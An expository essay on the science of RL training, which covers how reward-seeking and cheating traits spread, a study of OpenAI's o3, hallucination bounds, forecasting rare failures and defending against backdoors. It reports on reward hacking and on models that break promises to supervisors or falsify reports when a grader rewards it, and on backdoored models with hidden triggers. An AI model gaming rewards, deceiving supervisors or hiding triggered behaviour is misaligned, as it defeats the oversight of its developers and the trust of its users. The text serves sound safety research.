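Training acts on a model's traits much as natural selection does. A trait here is any feature of the model's responses or reasoning, such as thinking about the grader. Training makes well-rewarded responses more likely, so it also makes their traits more common, even if the model doesn't have reward as a goal. Alignment researcher Alex Turner (who writes as turntrout) describes reward as a "cognition-updater", a signal that changes how a system thinks. He criticized earlier writers for assuming that a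 trained system would adopt reward as its goal almost by definition.

In the simplest model, each training step multiplies the odds of a trait by the same factor, which depends on how much more reward the responses with the trait earn, so the log odds rise by a constant amount. Suppose a trait starts with odds of one in a million, and its log odds rise by 0.1 per step. The log odds must rise by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, before half of responses have the trait, which takes about 138 steps. Halving the reward advantage doubles the time, but making the trait a thousand times rarer at the start adds only about 69 steps. If this model were right, a trait's initial rarity would do little to stop training from making it common.

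A toy model by Geodesic, an alignment research group, gives reason to doubt the constant step. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the model being trained produces responses, and the algorithm adjusts it according to how their rewards compare with the average. A trait that rarely appears in those responses therefore has little influence on the adjustment. In Geodesic's equations, the adjustment to each option is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. With two options, the log odds of one with probability p change in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ and approaches zero as p does. The table compares Geodesic's model with the constant-step model, with a step of 0.1 at p = ½ in both.

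| Starting odds of the trait | Steps to parity, constant step | Steps to parity, step proportional to p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 138 | 2,500,000 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 69 | 2,500 |
| 1 to 19 | 29 | 62 |

The models give nearly the same results for common traits, but their results differ by a factor of about 18,000 for the rarest. A real training run can also reward a trait only if it appears in a response. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used runs of 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, for a total of 51,200 responses per run. A trait that occurs once in a million responses has about a 5% chance of appearing in such a run. Large companies' runs are far longer, and a trait can spread when training rewards similar ones. Still, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably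 finish training without some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

For reasoning about graders, the bottom row is more relevant than the top one. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The trait was therefore already common enough for selection to act on, though the figure doesn't show how common it was before training began.

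### When two traits earn the same reward

An honest motive and a dishonest one can both get the highest score. In the constant-step model, neither then becomes more common relative to the other. In Geodesic's equations, the more common motive increases its lead because it appears in more samples and so gets a larger update.

Suppose 6% of a model's responses come from an aligned way of thinking, 4% from a misaligned one and 90% from an ineffective one. Assume for simplicity that the first two always succeed in training and the third always fails. When the model's success rate reaches 99%, Geodesic's equations give shares of about 91.5% aligned, 7.5% misaligned and 1% ineffective. The ratio of aligned to misaligned responses has grown from 3:2 to about 12:1. If the aligned and misaligned shares are swapped at the start, they are also swapped at the end. The two training runs have identical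 success rates at every step, but if the misaligned way of thinking always fails outside the training distribution, the first model succeeds there about 91.5% of the time and the second about 7.5%.

Under these dynamics, two models with the same training record can differ because they had different mixes of motives before reinforcement learning. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. It cites one experimental demonstration, in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models a mixture of behaviours and found that reinforcement learning could produce similar patterns. Geodesic would like to see the effect in models that weren't built to show it.

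A flawed reward changes the outcome. In another version of the toy model, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the AI can solve only 80% of the problems, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the AI first learns to solve the problems properly. With enough further training, however, cheating takes over, because in these equations the option with the highest reward eventually dominates. A good starting point therefore only delays cheating, and the outcome depends on when the developers stop training.

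Traits can also spread without causing any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let z be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. The change in the trait's share is the covariance of w and z, a measure of how strongly they vary together. Suppose half of a model's responses are cheerful. If a step multiplies the probability of cheerful responses by 1.02 on average and of the others by 0.98, the cheerful share rises to 51%. Cheerfulness can spread this way even if it has no effect on the grade, just because the better responses happen to be cheerful.

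The paper first tested this on a small artificial policy, in which reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. As the equation predicted, a trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became less common. A trait that no action displayed could not change in either direction. The paper then extended the test to small language models. Equations of this kind describe how correlations lead to changes in traits, but forecasting a whole training run would require knowing the correlations in advance, and training keeps altering them.

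### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, makes a more specific prediction by modelling when training should produce reward-seeking. On each task, the system either seeks reward by reasoning about the grader or relies on a local skill, a habit suited only to that task. The more it uses either approach, the better it gets at that approach. In a single environment, meaning one type of training task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out better and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster.

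Adding environments can favour reward-seeking because learning transfers between them. A habit of checking what the grader rewards may be useful in a hundred environments, while a skill specific to one environment doesn't transfer. Suppose reward-seeking starts with odds of one in a million and gains 0.1 in log odds per step until the local skill catches up, which takes 50 steps of practice in that environment. With 500 steps in a single environment, reward-seeking gains 5 in total, for final odds of about one in 7,000. If the 500 steps are instead split equally among ten environments, and each step in one adds 0.02 in each of the others, reward-seeking gains 50 × 0.1 = 5 in each environment from training there and 450 × 0.02 = 9 from training in the others. The total of 14 is slightly more than the 13.8 needed for even odds. The amount of training is the same in both cases, but with ten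 environments no local skill gets enough practice to catch up.

In *Physics of RL*, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate depends on how rare reward-seeking is at the start. This relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which is why the essay refers to "toy scaling laws". The pattern still held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and in how much they had in common. It requires that reasoning about the grader helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do.

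Either condition could fail. The two approaches are separate in the model, so practice at solving a task honestly doesn't help a reward-seeker solve it. The essay calls this probably unrealistic and suggests that, with such help, reward-seeking would win more easily. A commenter gave a reason it might win less easily. Reasoning about the grader takes extra effort, and if it depends entirely on local skill to solve each task, training might do better to develop that skill further. Useful abilities such as arithmetic also transfer widely, so varied training should favour them too, along with, presumably, a general habit of working out what the user wants. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect general strategies, but reward-seeking in particular only where the grader and the intended goal differ or where thinking about the grader is more effective.

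*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, the variety that developers add to make models more capable and robust could also make this form of misalignment more likely.

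*Physics of RL* proposes a direct test. Researchers would fine-tune a language model to reason about its grader more often, then train copies on different numbers of environments. If the theory is right, copies trained on more environments should need less of this initial boost before reward-seeking takes over. According to the essay, checking the assumptions one at a time in existing commercial training runs is hopeless.

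### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

The best evidence on a commercial model comes from Højmark and colleagues, who studied four saved stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. To separate reward-seeking from honest behaviour, they had to make the model believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. They wrote thousands of fictional documents to this effect, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained the model on them, because capable models may recognize the same information in a prompt as a test.

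For example, one copy of the model got some documents describing a grader that preferred one way of writing loops in Python, and others describing users who preferred the alternative. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy uses its own grader's supposed preference more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader. The researchers first tried this test on models they had trained to please a particular party. The test generally identified the right party, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

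They then made 36 versions of each stage of o3, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, versions from later stages sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

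Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete its task. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports produced a similar result.

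These figures measure how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, not ordinary rates of lying. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The researchers also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. They checked other explanations, including that later stages absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found that none accounted for the trend.

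The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with automatic grading produces reward-seekers.

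Theory anticipated the o3 result only loosely. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023 had argued informally that training could produce models that pursue reward, and Højmark and colleagues tested that hypothesis. No theorem predicted the size of the effect or the tasks in which it would be weak. The equations in *Physics of RL* came after researchers had seen reward-seeking reasoning in training, as the essay notes. The prediction about variety is newer, and the o3 study doesn't test it. The study's four stages came from a single run, so the effect of more varied training can't be separated from the effect of more training.

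### When alignment training carries over

Training can also generalize well outside the training distribution, as Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a quite different test, in which the models themselves had to act in fictional dilemmas, their misconduct fell almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

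This last finding is the reverse of what the bound for changed distributions might suggest. Cases less similar to the test were more useful for behaviour in general than the most similar ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits how large the error can be, but similarity between distributions was evidently a poor guide to what the model would learn.

OpenAI has reported similar success with reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Its behaviour improved outside the training scenarios, and it became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. The researchers suspect that their synthetic training data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room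 to improve.

Anthropic's interpretability team has a less encouraging overall view. In its *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, because it is a general judgement from inside one company and they describe particular experiments that worked.

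No theory predicted which kinds of alignment training would carry over. Geodesic's model partly fits the successes, since it implies that a modest change in an AI's motives before reinforcement learning could grow during it. But the motives and the behaviour they produce in new situations are assumptions of the model. A developer would need to know whether ethical advice, stories or practice cases will change the right motive, and can't work that out from the model.

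### A search for positive theorems

In the 1980s, PAC learning and VC dimension helped to explain why learners do well on new cases from the same distribution as their training data. Aaronson proposes to start by asking whether comparable theorems could explain why modern systems so often do well on cases from a different distribution. He suggests sparsity and large margins as possible ingredients.

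A sparse rule depends on only a few features of its input. If it uses three features out of a thousand, changes in the other 997 can't affect it, so it keeps working wherever the right answer still depends on those three in the same way. A maximum-margin learner puts the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With a straight boundary and a margin of γ, any training example can shift by less than γ in any direction and still get the same label. Both ideas rely on a property of the rule the learner selects, instead of the worst case over a whole class of rules.

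Aaronson offers these as research problems, and applying them to alignment would take much more work. A preference for sparse rules might discourage scheming, because a schemer has to track everything an honest model tracks in training and also detect when training is over. But it might not discourage reward-seeking if predicting the grader takes fewer features than understanding what people want.

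## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Language models also state plausible falsehoods with confidence when answering questions much like those in their training data. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such errors, unlike deliberate deceit, do not require a hidden goal. Statistical ideas older than language models explain many of them, and theorists have used these ideas to recommend a change in how developers test models.

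### Counting what the training text leaves out

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the share of a sample that appears exactly once to estimate how often a new statement from the same source would be missing from the sample. Here, an estimated 20% of new statements would give the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

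If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that its birthday appeared only once and is therefore missing from the remaining text. A new statement comes from the same source, so it has about the same chance of being unfamiliar. The estimate works however common or rare the individual facts are. With 100 million statements, it is within 0.1 percentage points of the true figure with 99% confidence.

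The other idea is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) extends this idea to systems that generate text. It groups all possible statements by how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals that group's share of real text, and if it gives every statement within a group the same probability. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move to meet both conditions.

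A model that only repeats birthdays from its training text never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. It gives those birthdays 100% of its probability, but they make up only 80% of the birthday statements in new text. A calibrated model has to give the other 20% to birthdays it has not seen. Nothing in the training text indicates which of these are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

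### A lower bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala made this argument into a theorem. Let M be the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once. For any training method, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and at most one fact per document. It also assumes that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another.

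For the birthdays, M is 0.2 and the last term is negligible. But F/H is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound is vacuous. The theorem suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. The 2025 paper has a version that does work for birthdays. It replaces 300F/H with 2/364, and 7/√n with (35 + 6 ln n)/√n. For a calibrated model and 100 million statements, the bound is then

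0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

Kalai and colleagues give the figure as at least 20%, which leaves out the small terms. With only a million statements, these terms are large enough to lower the guarantee to about 8%.

Kalai and Vempala show that no general lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models can be much higher than M. They describe a method that repeats known facts most of the time and states random unseen ones at the rate M. It would make a useless language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most M.

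The assumption is that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in real text. Without the second part, the error term grows with the amount of training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. It derives further lower bounds to complement the original ones.

### From checking text to writing it

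The 2025 paper also connects hallucination with the yes-or-no classification problems of PAC learning. Imagine a test made up of equal parts real text, which is all valid, and errors drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can do this if we count an item as valid whenever the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues proved that

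error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − |V|/|E| − δ,

where V is the set of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration at the threshold.

The factor of two arises because each kind of item makes up only half of the test. There are two ways to mislabel an item:

- The model accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
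- The model rejects valid statements. If these make up a share q of real text, they make up q/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold a total probability of at least q. The valid ones among them get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together, so nearly all of q goes to errors.

In the birthday example, the model rejects the 20% of true statements it has never seen. These statements make up 10% of the test, and doubling that figure gives the 20% hallucination rate again.

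This theorem covers more than rare facts, because anything that makes labelling hard also makes writing unreliable. One cause is the lack of a pattern, as with birthdays, which are a practical case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Another is a model that can't represent the right rule. The trigram models of the 1980s chose each word based on only the previous two, so they could not use the subject of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", such a model must be wrong at least half the time.

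Newer models have weaknesses of the same kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. The theorem can be used to classify this error but not to predict it, because prediction requires first finding out which rules a given model represents badly.

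### Does the bound apply to chatbots?

The bound on rare facts does not cover the best-known hallucinations. A US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited non-existent cases, and early chatbots often invented academic references. Publications usually appear many times in a large training text, on authors' own pages, in indexes and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to invent references, and they suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. Their bound also does not require errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

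Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. If a model gave all the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should remove the discrepancy. Chatbots then go through post-training, including RLHF and other reinforcement learning. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A sufficiently miscalibrated model can have a hallucination rate of zero without violating the theorem.

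Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this trade-off in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about zero to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the hallucination rate could be lower than the share of facts appearing once without violating the bound.

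Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training made the model overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly under ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The experiments support the general relationship between rare facts, calibration and hallucination, but they don't establish a training method for large models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

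With retrieval, a model looks up documents before answering, so it doesn't need to remember a fact that appears only once in its training text. Kalai and Vempala regard their theorem as a reason to consult a database, even one built entirely from that text. But a search can't supply an unpublished birthday, and it may not help with counting letters.

The simplest objection is that a model can always say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues agree. They point out that a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every other question. Under their theorem, "I don't know" is a valid response, so a model that always gives it makes no errors, but such a model is badly miscalibrated because real text contains answers. Kalai and Vempala had already written, despite their title, that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination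 is inevitable". The 2025 paper states that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

The theorem uses "calibrated" to describe how often a model produces each kind of statement, whereas the word ordinarily describes someone whose confidence matches how often they are right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala blames post-training for destroying calibration, although the theorem implies that a base model must lose calibration to stop hallucinating. The two claims are compatible if they concern different kinds of calibration. An assistant that answers when it is probably right and otherwise says it doesn't know departs from the frequencies in its training text but represents its confidence accurately.

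### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often guess when they could abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof is trivial, as the paper acknowledges, and it applies equally to models that can search. Of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

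Accuracy is thus another proxy reward, and the remedy is to change it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

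For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if it answers, while one that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. The newer suggestion is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call an open rubric, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the work published in *Nature*, tests this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It compares four models' results with and without a simple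 safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
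| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raises every model's score, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty also raises all four models' scores even without the safeguard. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four still score below zero without the safeguard, so they would do better by never answering. To follow the rule, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. Earlier studies found that models' internal activity and answers to follow-up questions contain information about this chance, so training may be able to improve the estimate.

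It is less certain that accuracy scores are the main reason chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores. This is plausible, but their proof covers only the best strategy for a given test. OpenAI's own models are a partial counterexample. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, and its *Why language models hallucinate* describes errors as worse than abstentions. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, GPT-5-mini would lead by about 51 points per hundred questions. Under instructions to guess, it was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

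Open rubrics also have a practical problem. Users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, and the right threshold depends on the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that this makes tests with unstated rules more realistic. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still present guesses as fact in conversation.

### Rates and scoring in 2026

Developers have adopted part of this scoring. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. According to the card for Mythos 5.1, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers, which would have raised its score on accuracy alone, but it also gave more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly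 lower. At most about half of the additional answers can therefore have been right.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5, a more capable model, answered confidently when it was in fact unsure. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

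Such percentages are hard to compare because the questions and definitions differ. AIgazine reported that the older GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that rewards models for admitting uncertainty. These figures can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to more than 100%. If the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, the model gave wrong answers to about 45% of all questions and abstained on about 5%.

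AA-Omniscience and the net score both follow the principle that a wrong answer should score lower than no answer, but neither carries out the full proposal, which is to state a range of penalties in the main benchmarks. In April 2026 Kalai and colleagues still described right-or-wrong grading as the norm, based on leaderboards they had examined in June 2025. It is harder to judge whether the proposal has affected training. Hallucination rates had already fallen substantially by then, and RLHF, retrieval and consistency checks all reduce them, so lower rates are not evidence that developers now penalize wrong answers in training.

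## Finding rare or hidden bad behaviour in a trained model

Ordinary benchmarks can measure hallucination because it is common. A failure that happens once in a million uses may never appear in a test, and a model that misbehaves only when given a secret cue will pass every test that lacks the cue. Developers can look for such failures by testing the model or by examining its weights.

### What a clean test record proves

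Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). That bound equals 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. A developer whose model has passed all n tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is the PAC bound for a class containing only one rule.

A model that passes 100,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.003%. If people use it a billion times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure. Better analysis of the same results can't improve the limit much, because a model with a failure rate of 1/n passes all n tests 37% of the time.

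Like other PAC guarantees, the rule fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use. If a model recognizes 99% of the 100,000 tests and always behaves well on those, only 1,000 tests are informative, and the limit rises to 0.3%, or 3 million failures a day. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no limit. Developers rarely know what share of their tests a model recognizes.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

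Recording only whether a model passes or fails on each query can miss rare behaviour, because a query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if repeated 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

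The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare maxima such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

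Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least e^(−16), about one in 9 million, and the top query reaches e^(−8), about one in 3,000. The exponent halves as the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the top query among 10,000 should reach about e^(−4), or 2%, and the top query among 100,000 about e^(−2), or 14%. The developer would then have warning of a serious failure without having seen one in the test.

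Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sizes of test and deployment. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

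Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation to get from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked when the researchers varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and tested it on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

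*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines extreme value theory with a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk. If a share s of all queries exceeds some level of risk, the chance that n queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If one query in a million exceeds that level, a million queries have a 63% chance of including at least one.

We can learn much more from a test with these methods than with the 3/n rule, but they need stronger assumptions. The experiments of Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses takes six. The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Above all, the forecast assumes that the worst queries continue a trend visible in milder ones.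 If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, its elicitation probability may be practically zero without the password and nearly 1 with it, and no trend among the queries without the password would reveal this.

### A game between attacker and defender

Researchers call a behaviour of this kind a backdoor, and the input that activates it a trigger. Tests may fail to find the trigger, and under cryptographic assumptions, even someone who can read every weight cannot efficiently detect some planted backdoors. The best-known argument for this in machine learning comes from a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Aaronson notes that other researchers have recently pointed out technical issues with it, and he thinks more work is needed.

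A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. It may be enough to recognize it when it arrives, in time to block the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit group in Berkeley, California. The game uses a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no, and proceeds as follows:

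1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender must work out which.

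The defender can read the function and run it on as many random inputs as they like. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker, including those who know it.

The game makes the attacker commit to f before the trigger is drawn at random, which stops them from removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Suppose every function in the class outputs yes on exactly one input. An attacker who chose both functions after seeing the trigger could pick an f that outputs yes only on the trigger, and an f* that outputs yes only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function with one random yes and an unrelated input on which it outputs no, so they could only guess.

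With unlimited computing time, a class's defendability depends almost entirely on its VC dimension d, the same quantity that determines whether it is PAC learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender loses with probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by relearning the function. They label a batch of random inputs with the function they received, and a learning algorithm uses the batch to predict the output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with many fresh batches, take a majority vote of the predictions, and reject the input if the vote differs from the function's own output. This works because the backdoored function and the original agree almost everywhere, so most batches contain only labels that match the original, and the learner predicts the original's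 output.

Larger batches make the predictions more accurate, but they are more likely to include an input on which the two functions disagree. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) inputs per batch, which keeps the chance of including such an input below one in five. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs, and a defender who takes enough votes loses at most about 1.5% of games. A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to defend against this way, because the defender can use larger batches.

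If ε is at least 1/d, the defender cannot detect the backdoor. The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters, makes them equally likely, and gives each a random label. Reversing the trigger's label produces another random labelling, which the defender cannot distinguish from the original.

### Why defence can be easier than learning

The algorithm behind this theorem takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, and the rest of the strategy still works. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defence, provided ε is small enough.

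A class of functions can be defendable against backdoors without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues show this with an artificial class of random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function f* close to the original f, and defence is trivial. Yet no efficient learner can predict a random function on inputs it has not seen. Storing these functions would require impossibly large tables, so the proof lets programs consult a shared source of random answers instead. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that some classes of efficiently computable functions that only look random are also defendable but not efficiently learnable.

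Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability at least 2^(−k). The defender rejects the suspicious input if its leaf is too deep.

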